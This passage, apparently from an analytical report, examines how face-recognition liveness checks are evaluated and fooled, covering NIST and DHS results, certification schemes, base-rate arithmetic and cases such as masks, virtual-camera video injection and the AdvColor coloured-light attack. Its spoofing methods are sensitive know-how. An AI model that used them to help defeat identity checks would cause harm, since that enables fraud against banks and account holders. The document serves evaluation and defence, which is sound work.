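| Photograph or screen, frame cropped out | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Each figure in the table is from the algorithm that did best on that measure. These algorithms came from several companies, and no single product matched all the figures. Ngan explains in NIST's *What's Wrong With This Picture?* that some algorithms caught two or three of the attack types, but none caught them all.

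In the ordinary photograph tests, the camera image usually showed the edges of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. When NIST cropped these out, error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases a great deal. The algorithms had evidently been using the hands and edges as signs of a fake, and an attacker can keep both out of view.

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect. It kept the others secret so that developers couldn't tune their software to them. This makes it hard to judge how serious the 13% figure for Type 4 is, because the disguise could be expensive or cheap. All the attacks NIST chose, including Type 4, had already been publicly documented.

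Concealment was harder to detect. At the same false alarm rate of 1%, the best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attacks, 6% of cropped photographs and 5% of silicone masks. Only 27 of the 82 algorithms performed this task, so part of the difference may come from picking the best result from a smaller group.

NIST also added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation. Because NIST picked the four from the top performers in the same evaluation, the gain might be smaller on new attacks.

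The evaluation did not cover depth or infrared sensors, checks that use requested gestures or flashing lights, or injection attacks. Its results therefore have little bearing on Face ID or on a banking app that asks the customer to turn their head. They are most relevant to a server that judges an ordinary selfie without further contact with the user.

### What zero misses prove

The 0% for silicone masks comes from 207 pictures. If an algorithm's true miss rate is *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance that it misses none of *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

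$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an algorithm detects all 207 mask attacks in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 1.4%. An algorithm that missed 1.4% of such masks would still get a perfect score in one test out of 20. A laboratory would need 299 attacks without a miss to get the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that each picture is an independent test, but pictures of the same mask are not independent. If the 207 pictures showed only ten masks and the algorithm always gave the same answer for a given mask, the test would amount to ten attempts, and the upper bound would be 26%. NIST's video test had only ten clips of silicone masks, so even a perfect score on those would leave the same uncertainty.

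Luck also usually contributes to the best score in a large comparison of algorithms. An algorithm with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 12% chance of missing none of 207 independent attacks. If ten such algorithms took part and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one missed none would be about 74%. In practice the chance would be lower, because the algorithms were all tested on the same pictures and their errors would overlap.

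The bound also applies only to masks like those in the test. A more skilled maker, or one using a new material, could produce a mask that the algorithm misses nearly every time.

### The Homeland Security tests

Homeland Security's tests are newer than NIST's and closer to how people use these products. In its 2024 demonstration, 661 volunteers took selfies on phones. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports results for six active systems, which volunteers used in person, and 15 passive ones, which analyzed pictures or videos taken beforehand. The department wanted each system to reject less than 3% of genuine users and miss less than 3% of attacks.

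None of the active systems met the target for genuine users. They rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, and most rejected older people significantly more often. They did better on security, and two caught every attack. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the target for genuine users, and two stopped every attack. One of those two came from ID R&D, whose *IDLive Face* reports that the evaluation included 1,200 attacks. If the system faced all of them and they were independent, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.25%. If the department divided them equally among three classes of difficulty, the bound for each class is about 0.75%.

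The 2025 rally tested 18 liveness systems, and the results came out in March 2026. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, describes three classes of attack: printouts and screen replays (class A), masks and cut-out photographs (class B), and attacks that need special hardware or more money (class C). The department published the results under code names, but three vendors have identified themselves:

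| System | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | About 0.5% |
| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy, active | 0% | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on iPhone |

Only one of the 12 passive systems, Paravision's, met the threshold for missed attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. By Paravision's account, the next-best passive system missed roughly 14% of attacks, about eight times as many as its own. A buyer who chose a passive product at random in 2025 would therefore probably have got one that missed at least one attack in eight.

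Two companies claim to have come first. Paravision says it beat the best active system on security, but it is comparing itself with Idemia, the only active system that met every threshold. Identy stopped every attack and failed only because it rejected slightly more than 5% of genuine iPhone users. A bank that worries more about fraud than about losing customers might prefer Identy.

Paravision also says that it was about ten times faster than Idemia, at 2.3 seconds against 23, but the two times cover different steps. According to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the passive systems processed samples that the testers had already collected, while the active test included the whole process of capturing a face. The passive times therefore leave out the time a customer would need to take a selfie.

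It's hard to tell from the two rounds whether the industry improved. Active systems were allowed to reject up to 3% of genuine users in 2024 and 5% in 2025, so Idemia's 4.8% rejection rate passed in the second round but would have failed in the first. Idemia caught every attack in 2024 and missed 3.3% in 2025, but its product didn't necessarily get worse, because the attacks and the software may both have changed.

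### Bad light and unfamiliar phones

NIST set each threshold on the same genuine pictures that it used in the test, so that exactly 1% of them failed. But a bank has to set its threshold before it sees its customers. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), a study sponsored by Homeland Security, shows how far the real failure rate can differ from the intended one.

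The team photographed 634 volunteers with three phone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their own systems to reject 1% of genuine users. A system passed if it rejected under 3% on every phone:

| Conditions | Systems that passed | Predicted rejection rate for a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
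| Automatic capture, without staff | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One system rejected no users in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of iPhone users and 4% of Samsung users. Another rejected 44% of Samsung users even in office light. A statistical model suggests that the phone matters nearly as much as the vendor, yet a certification test may use only a few of the thousands of phone models that customers own.

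The effect of automatic capture is less certain than the table suggests. The lamps in that part of the study gave warmer light from a different direction, so the absence of staff may not explain the whole increase.

The study included no attacks, so it can't show whether darkness also helps a thief. But the researchers warn that if too many customers fail at night, the operator may loosen the threshold for everyone, and the system will then miss more attacks in good light too. A low APCER measured in a laboratory no longer applies after such a change.

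### When nearly everyone is genuine

Laboratories often test roughly equal numbers of attacks and genuine users, as NIST did. In real use, attacks are rare, so even a small BPCER (the share of genuine users wrongly flagged as attacks) can produce far more false alarms than detections.

Suppose that a service handles a million attempts, of which 100 are attacks. With a BPCER of 1% and an APCER of 7%, as in NIST's best result for undisclosed type 1, it flags about 10,000 genuine users and 93 attackers. If *π* is the share of attempts that are attacks, the chance that a flagged person is an attacker is

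$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{APCER})}{\pi\,(1-\text{APCER})+(1-\pi)\,\text{BPCER}}\approx 0.9\%$$

Now suppose the operator wants to miss only 1% of attacks and accepts a BPCER of 6.9%, the other figure for the same type. The service misses one attack instead of seven, but flags about 69,000 genuine users. Each extra detection adds about 9,800 false alarms. At $2 per alarm reviewed, the change saves the bank money only if a successful attack costs it more than about $19,700.

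The 7% and the 6.9% come from two different algorithms, each the best at its own setting. An operator who adjusted the threshold of either one to the other setting would at best match the other algorithm's result there.

If the service sends flagged customers to a second check with the same error rates as the first setting, and the errors of the two checks are independent, only about 100 genuine users fail both, along with about 86 attackers. Staff could easily review that many cases. However, the second check gives flagged attackers another chance, and about seven in every hundred get through, so the number caught falls from 93 to 86. If both checks relied on the same clues, they would tend to flag the same genuine users, so the second check would clear fewer of them.

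### Hong Kong's 96%

Banks and their suppliers often publish a single accuracy figure instead of two error rates. Ping An Digital Bank, for example, reported a detection accuracy of over 96% for software that checks customers' selfies for signs of forgery, in an announcement reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026). The bank tested the software in a supervised test environment, or "sandbox", run by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA. In October 2025, the regulator announced that 20 banks and 14 technology companies would try 27 uses of generative AI in the sandbox (HKMA, 2025). Trials began in early 2026, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating AI Innovation*.

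Accuracy is normally the share of all decisions that are right:

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\,(1-\text{APCER})+(1-\pi)\,(1-\text{BPCER})$$

If half the test pictures were fakes, an accuracy of 96% is compatible with very different products. These are the results they would give for a million attempts with 100 attacks:

| APCER | BPCER | Attacks caught, of 100 | Genuine users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
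| 8% | 0% | 92 | 0 |
| 4% | 4% | 96 | About 40,000 |
| 0% | 8% | 100 | About 80,000 |

The first product would be excellent for most banks, and the third would be very expensive to run. The share of fakes in the test matters just as much. If only 4% of the pictures were fakes, software that approved everything would catch none of them and still score 96%. Among the million attempts above, it would score 99.99%. "Detection accuracy" could also mean the share of fakes that the software caught. In that case, the APCER is under 4% and the BPCER could be anything.

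Ping An didn't give the number of pictures, the kinds of fake or either error rate. It also didn't say whether the software had trained on fakes from the same programs, which matters because detectors often fail on unfamiliar data. The bank's supplier, OneConnect, belongs to the same corporate group. The two companies received guidance from a regulator through the sandbox, but the 96% is the bank's own figure.

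OneConnect advertises a higher detection rate, over 99% for its anti-fraud platform, according to *金融壹账通携手平安数字银行完成香港金管局GenA.I.沙盒测试，以“AI对抗AI”提升反深度伪造能力* (2026), an account of the same project by the Chinese news site 千龙网. The article also reports that financial institutions in mainland China have used the technology more than 90 million times and that it has stopped over 20,000 attacks. That is about one blocked attack for every 4,500 uses, so the invented rate of one in 10,000 used here is plausible.

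The two totals also limit the possible false alarm rate. With a BPCER of 1%, 90 million uses would have produced about 900,000 false alarms. Either the company counted only alarms that somebody later confirmed, or its software flags no more than about 0.02% of uses. A threshold that lenient would probably let through more fakes than one would expect from the 99% figure. The true number of attacks is unknown, because nobody can count those the software missed and no one reported.

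### What a certificate covers

Certification turns test results into a pass or a fail. ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test and what to report but doesn't set a pass mark, so each laboratory or industry body chooses its own attacks and limits. If a vendor advertises "ISO 30107-3 compliance" without naming the scheme and level, buyers can't tell which attacks the system was tested against or what limits it had to meet.

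iBeta, an American testing laboratory, grades its tests by the effort behind the attacks. Level 1 uses cheap copies such as prints and screen replays, Level 2 uses more expensive ones such as masks, and Level 3 goes further still. The FIDO Alliance certifies complete biometric components, so its laboratories test the matcher and liveness detection together and count accepted impersonations separately for each type of attack.

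Google's rules for Android sort a phone's face unlock into three classes, partly by how often a copy of the owner's face fools it. The limit is 7% for the strongest class and 20% for the middle one. Banking apps can use the strongest class to approve a login or payment. The weakest class can unlock the phone, but apps can't use it to confirm who the user is. This helps explain why manufacturers can sell phones that a photograph can unlock, and why most British banking apps don't accept face unlock on those phones.

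| Scheme | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| iBeta levels | The liveness check resisted copies that took a certain effort to make | Better copies, weaknesses in the matcher |
| FIDO component certification | The complete component rarely accepted the attacks in the test | Other types of attack, fraud at enrolment |
| Android classes | Apps can rely on the phone's own face unlock to a stated degree | Selfie checks that a bank runs on its server |

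Presentation attack tests don't cover injection, so some laboratories now test for it separately. The numbering of test levels can confuse buyers, because a higher level doesn't necessarily mean that the test used a better mask. For example, FaceTec (2025), a vendor that lists its own test results, has a Level 5 certificate that covers injection. Its software rejected all 48 attacks in that test, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 6% on the attack success rate, if the attacks were independent.

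Certificates apply to particular software on particular devices. Incode advertises that it was the first to reach iBeta's Level 3 on both iOS and Android. A vendor has to achieve the level separately on each because the two systems handle the camera differently. FaceTec's certificates list the software version. If a vendor later retrains its model to reject fewer customers in dim light, the old certificate doesn't show whether the new model still stops masks.

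Software that rejects no genuine users in a laboratory test may still reject some in a harder test. Identy reports that its software missed no attacks and rejected no genuine users in iBeta's Level 1 and 2 tests. In the Homeland Security rally, which was harder, it again missed no attacks but rejected some genuine users on both kinds of phone.

### Testers who adapt

Most of these tests use a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance. A determined thief would instead adjust each attempt based on how the system responded to the last one. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) recommends a version of this approach, in which testers use repeated rounds to find the copies that work best against the product being tested.

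The difference can be large. Suppose that a tester can make 20 variants of a mask and that each has a 5% chance of being one that the system reliably accepts. A fixed test that uses every variant equally would find an APCER of about 5% on average. But the chance that at least one of the 20 works is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

and a thief who found it could keep using it. An APCER of 5% could therefore conceal a better-than-even chance that a patient attacker ends up with a mask that nearly always works.

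After searching for the most effective variant of an attack, testers should measure that variant again on fresh attempts. If they try 20 variants ten times each, the highest-scoring one will often have been partly lucky, just as the best of NIST's 82 algorithms may have been.

Adaptive testing matters most after a repair. A fixed test would have confirmed only that WeChat's first repair stopped the original attack. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for a way around each repair and succeeded twice more.

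However, the results depend on the testers' knowledge, time and equipment. A team that can see the liveness score after each failed attempt learns much faster than one that sees only "accepted" or "rejected", so a product may look stronger because its vendor gave the testers less access. A fair report would state all three factors, which are roughly those in the standard's concept of attack potential.

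FaceTec lists a 2025 test in which specialists spent 200 hours trying to break into its software and found no vulnerability of medium severity or above. If such testers find flaws at a steady average rate, finding none in 200 hours is still compatible with a rate as high as one every 67 hours. In practice the rate varies, because testers find the easiest flaws first and a new technique can expose several at once. Two products are also hard to compare this way, because each team will have tried different attacks. Using a fixed set of attacks is better for ranking products, though letting testers adapt their attacks is a better way to find out whether a particular product can be beaten.

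## What a successful evasion proves about a model

When a tester or a thief does beat a particular product, people often draw a conclusion about face models in general. Written out, the argument is:

1. The system accepted an impostor.
2. A learned model caused the error.
3. The conditions resemble real use.
4. Therefore, face models are not robust.

The premises concern one system on one occasion, so they don't support a conclusion about every face model. If true, they would show only that this version of this model makes the wrong decision on an input that a real attacker could produce. In most of the well-known cases, though, at least one premise is false or unproven.

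### Whether the system accepted an impostor

Some cases had no impostor. Kneron's tester wore a mask of his own face, and the Tencent researchers unlocked a phone with the face of its sleeping owner. Both systems accepted an attempt they should have rejected, but each identified the right person.

Where there was an impostor, the strength of the evidence depends on who produced it. In a staged demonstration, such as Bkav's films, people who want to show a weakness choose the device, the victim, the moment and what to publish. A careful demonstration shows that a deception is possible. A controlled test, such as Homeland Security's, counts every attempt, which gives a rate, but only for the attacks the laboratory prepared. A prosecuted crime shows that a method worked against the defences of a live service and that someone considered it worth the effort. But a court can decide who committed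 the crime without establishing which component failed. Reports of the ABN AMRO trial, for example, still differ on which picture the man altered.

One success is also weak evidence of how often an attack works. Suppose 100 teams try to fool a phone, each with a 3% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%, and on average three will. If three succeed and only they publish, readers will see no failures.

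Unpublished failures make attacks look more reliable than they are, but undetected fraud biases the record the other way by making crime look rarer than it is. A bank can't report an account that it still believes is genuine, and the frauds that come to light may be the clumsier ones. The ABN AMRO scheme ran for months before a man's selfie arrived with a woman's identity document. Nobody knows how large either bias is, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

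### Which part failed

A system can accept an impostor even when its matcher works perfectly. The table gives one case for each part that can fail. The last column is for a hypothetical matcher that is more robust but still accepts genuine customers as often as before.

| Case | Part that failed | Would a more robust matcher have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed eyeglass frames, 2016 | Matcher | Yes |
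| Kneron's masks at payment terminals | Liveness model | No, the mask showed the wearer's own face |
| Photographs at Hive Box lockers | Sensor, which recorded only a flat image | No, the photograph showed the right person |
| Shanghai tax invoices | Software, which took a video file for camera footage | No, the video showed the right person |
| Wigs and forged licences | Enrolment | No, the selfie and the licence showed the same man |
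| Glasses on a sleeping owner | Consent | No, the face was the owner's |

Only the eyeglass frames depended on a mistake about whose face it was. The table includes one case of each type, however common that type is, so this doesn't mean that matchers cause one failure in six.

Some of the assignments are debatable. Google's recent phones use an ordinary camera to reject photographs, so a good liveness model might have protected the parcel lockers without a new sensor. The software wrongly classified the sleeping owner as paying attention, but because Apple had chosen to require less evidence from people in glasses.

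Liveness detectors are usually learned models too. If Kneron's account is right, its masks are evidence against the robustness of a liveness model, but they aren't evidence that the matcher can't tell people apart.

In RealAI's phone test, a better matcher or a better liveness model might have prevented the unlocking. If a phone unlocks only when both models accept the face, a rejection by either would have kept it locked, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the failure. The failure is even harder to attribute for the ABN AMRO selfies, because whether a better matcher would have rejected them depends on how much of his own face the man left in the pictures, and no public account includes that detail.

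### Whether a real attacker could do it

Research on adversarial examples has often graded an attack by how hard its changes are for a person to see. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong measure where nobody is looking, such as at an unattended door. Its deliberately conspicuous attack, AdvColor, shines coloured light on a printed photograph of the victim, using a lamp and tripod that together cost less than $38. A computer search finds colours that make the liveness model err.

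In the best physical conditions, 96% of the coloured photographs passed the liveness model, compared with 7% of the same kind of print in ordinary light. The reported overall success rate was 88% when the test included an image-quality check and a matcher. A single colour could also be reused on photographs it hadn't been tailored to, and these passed the liveness model up to 95% of the time.

The team then asked 40 people in the industry to compare AdvColor with other types of attack. About 78% thought attacks with visible changes were more harmful in practice than those with invisible ones, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. All 40 said cheap equipment was a main factor in how threatening an attack is. Over 90% named simple equipment and the ability to produce many fakes quickly, and 70% named needing little technical knowledge. Cao and colleagues therefore propose three measures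 to replace invisibility: how little expertise an attack needs, how easily someone can learn it, and how cheaply and easily they can carry it out. AdvColor scored highest on all three, followed by other attacks that change colours, then printed patches, and finally invisible changes to image files.

The survey usefully corrects research that treats an attack as more serious because nobody can see it, but it's weaker as a ranking of attacks. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and judged the attacks from descriptions and success rates that the team supplied, including those for its own attack. Half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks, but the survey didn't measure any losses.

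An attack also has to work on the product in question, but the 96% came from a research model. The team photographed the prints with a phone and ran the pictures through openly available models on a computer. When it tried 500 photographs on two companies' commercial liveness models, the success rates were 10.6% and 3.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 96%, because for the commercial test the team chose the colours and camera positions at random instead of searching for the best ones. It also didn't report how many *uncoloured* prints the two commercial models accepted, so we can't tell whether the coloured light helped, made no difference or made the prints easier to detect.

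The survey's measures can be combined with a success rate. If one attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *V*, an attack is profitable on average when

$$pV>c$$

so each success costs the attacker *c*/*p*. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, says it passed on reports in early 2025 of criminal marketplaces that sold a person's details, documents and a video selfie for $12. If 5% of attempts with such a package succeeded, each success would cost $240. A $4,000 custom silicone mask that worked 90% of the time on its one victim would cost about $4,400 per success. The mask is far more reliable, but it would only be worth buying for a rich victim.

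Some attacks require more access to the victim's image than others. A mask maker may need many good pictures or a person willing to model for the mask, while a single photograph can be enough for an injected video. *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in June 2026 police in Jiaozhou, in China's Shandong province, broke up a group that had bought names, identity numbers and photographs for less than $2 a profile. The group animated the photographs with AI and fed the videos to social media and short-video apps through virtual cameras. It allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts.

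That number is better evidence of repeatability than any demonstration in this field. Even if it is several times too high, the method must have worked on many different faces. As in Shanghai, though, the videos showed the right people, so the case isn't evidence of a flaw in the matchers.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of forged identity documents, sorts forgeries by what the forger must be able to do. Its lowest class includes printed copies, documents shown on a screen and text replaced with basic editing software, and its highest consists of whole documents made by generative AI. But a technically advanced attack can still be easy for a criminal to use, because someone who buys a forgery doesn't need the skill to make it.

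Software updates limit how long a result applies. A successful attack on a phone in 2021 is evidence about the software the phone ran that year. Attack tools also improve, so a system that resisted attacks in the past might not resist them today.

Laboratory conditions can favour the defence, although critics usually say they favour the attacker. Biometric Update's *Shufti warns that lab‑tested deepfake tools are failing in the real world* quotes the technology chief of Shufti, an identity-check vendor, as saying that the conditions of fraud tests barely resemble those of real checks. Shufti has a commercial interest in saying so, but independent experiments with dim light and unfamiliar datasets also suggest that laboratory tests can overrate defences. The third premise can therefore be false in a way that makes the conclusion more likely to be true.

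### What the blocked selfies have in common

People use the word "deepfake" for several different attacks, which makes cases hard to compare. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud in September 2026, intended as a common language for selfie fraud. Persona says the taxonomy and its accompanying dataset are aligned with the attacks it sees every day. An earlier guide (Persona, 2026) distinguished a face swap, which puts one person's features on another, from a digital avatar, an AI-made version of a real person. The guide usually places AI-generated faces in a separate class of synthetic faces and morphs. A wholly invented face has no living victim who might notice a strange account in their own name.

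Persona's report on the first half of 2026 sorts attacks in a simpler way, by how the selfie reached the system and whether it contained AI-made material. It covers about 27 million selfies that failed the company's checks for reasons linked to fraud:

| How it arrived | No AI content | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the camera | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injected | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

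About 86% of the attacks were presentation attacks, and most of those used no AI. AI content was only slightly more common among injected selfies (25%) than among those shown to a camera (23%). According to Persona, many of the injected videos show real people who were tricked into recording a selfie, or paid to record one without fully understanding its purpose, so a detector that looks for AI content would correctly find none. About 82% of the injections used a virtual camera, which suggests that most attackers choose the easy method, much as the 40 survey respondents expected.

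However, these are only the attacks that Persona caught, and the ones it missed could look very different. If its checks stop 99% of presentation attacks but only 80% of injections, they would have missed about 235,000 presentation attacks and 940,000 injections. Injections would make up 14% of the blocked selfies but 80% of the successful attacks. The table shows what attackers commonly try, so it can't show which type does the most damage.

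Persona's total also counts attempts rather than criminals, so a program that submits the same fake 1,000 times adds 1,000 to it. Persona treated every failed selfie as fraudulent, although its customers set different thresholds and some of the people rejected must have been honest.

In "identity muling", which Persona described in a January 2026 paper, real people willingly share their identities or complete the check on a criminal's behalf. This leaves little for any face model to detect, because the face, the document and the live presence can all be genuine. Persona says fraudsters are turning to this method as systems get better at detecting deepfakes. If so, a more robust model can work as intended and still reduce total fraud by less than its error rate suggests.

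### Rare failures and layered controls

There is a strong argument for worrying about a single successful evasion, because an attacker who finds a rare weakness once can reuse it and sell it to others. The Jiaozhou group allegedly repeated its method tens of thousands of times. If each false account had cost the platforms only $5, the total for 80,000 accounts would have been $400,000.

Operators can answer that a fooled model needn't lead to a large loss. Let *p* be the chance that an attack fools the face check, *q* the chance that it then also gets past every other control, and *L* the most that the thief can take. The average loss per attempt is at most

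$$p\,q\,L$$

In a hypothetical example, 20% of attacks pass bank A's face check, but its other controls stop 90% of those, and it limits transfers to $1,000. Only 1% of attacks pass bank B's face check, but it has no other controls and a transfer limit of $20,000. On average, bank A loses up to $20 per attempt and bank B up to $200.

Now suppose attackers find a method that always fools the face check at either bank. The loss per attempt rises to $100 at bank A and $20,000 at bank B. Layered controls therefore help most in the situation the worst-case argument describes, though they help less if the attacker can search for a way past them too. If bank A's second control were a texted code and the thief had also taken over the victim's phone number, the bank would lose $1,000 per attempt.

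People who cite low fraud losses and people who cite successful attacks are mostly answering different questions. Bank A's losses can be low even if its face model isn't robust, and the bank isn't necessarily careless if someone fools the model. Persona notes that a single missed fake costs some organisations a few dollars and others tens of thousands, so the same model could be good enough for one and too risky for another. Persona recommends limiting the number of attempts and checking devices, behaviour and links between accounts.

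The argument that other layers of security will limit the harm from a fooled model is weakest where facial recognition is the only layer. A company can refund a fraudulent payment, but no transaction limit restricts what an intruder can take once a door opens, and the owner of a stolen parcel may only learn of the theft later.

### Replacing one part at a time

To find out how much a model contributed to a failure, testers can replace that model, leave everything else alone and repeat the same attacks. An invented set of results might look like this:

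| Matcher | Liveness model | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 40% |
| New | Old | 38% |
| Old | New | 5% |
| New | New | 4% |

Here the old liveness model caused most of the successes. For RealAI's glasses, the second row might instead have shown a large drop, which would be good evidence that the successes were due to the matchers. The comparison is only fair if each version rejects the same share of genuine users.

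Cao and colleagues came close to such an experiment when they retrained only the liveness model, adding the most damaging colours to its training pictures, and then attacked it again in simulation. The share of attacks that fooled the liveness model fell from 100% to 85%, and the reported overall success rate fell from 94% to 77%.

The size of the improvement depends on what the paper means by the "overall" success rate. The paper defines it as a share of the attacks that had already passed the liveness and quality checks, but also describes it as the success rate against the whole system. If the definition is right, the whole-system rate after retraining was at most 0.85 × 0.77, or 65%, and the improvement was about 29 percentage points instead of 17.

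The retrained model also performed worse on pictures without coloured light, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.98 for the original. Some of its resistance may therefore have come from changes that made it work less well for honest users.

The same experiment shows why testers should both repeat the old attacks and let the attacker search again. The retrained model made errors on 19% of a fixed set of coloured pictures, compared with 40% to 58% for eight other defences. When the attack could search for new colours, it fooled the model 85% of the time. The 19% and 85% figures count slightly different things, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Repeating old attacks helps to show which part caused the original failure, and a new search tests whether the replacement is robust.

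Testers can also use the same fake each time and change how they deliver it. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites, examined services that estimate age from a selfie, which 10 of its 15 providers offered. It delivered its test media on a second screen in front of a real camera, through an emulated phone, and through a modified phone. If a service rejects a video from the emulated phone but accepts the same file from the modified one, the video's content can't explain the difference, so the service must have detected the emulator. Results from the second screen are harder to compare because filming a screen changes the picture. These services judge age instead of identity, but the same method would work equally well for testing a bank's identity checks.

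Replacing a component requires the operator's cooperation or a copy of the system. For a past fraud, the operator may have better evidence in its records. ABN AMRO's match score for the man's selfie and the woman's document would show whether the matcher accepted the pair, and the presence of a liveness score would show that the bank had checked for a live person.
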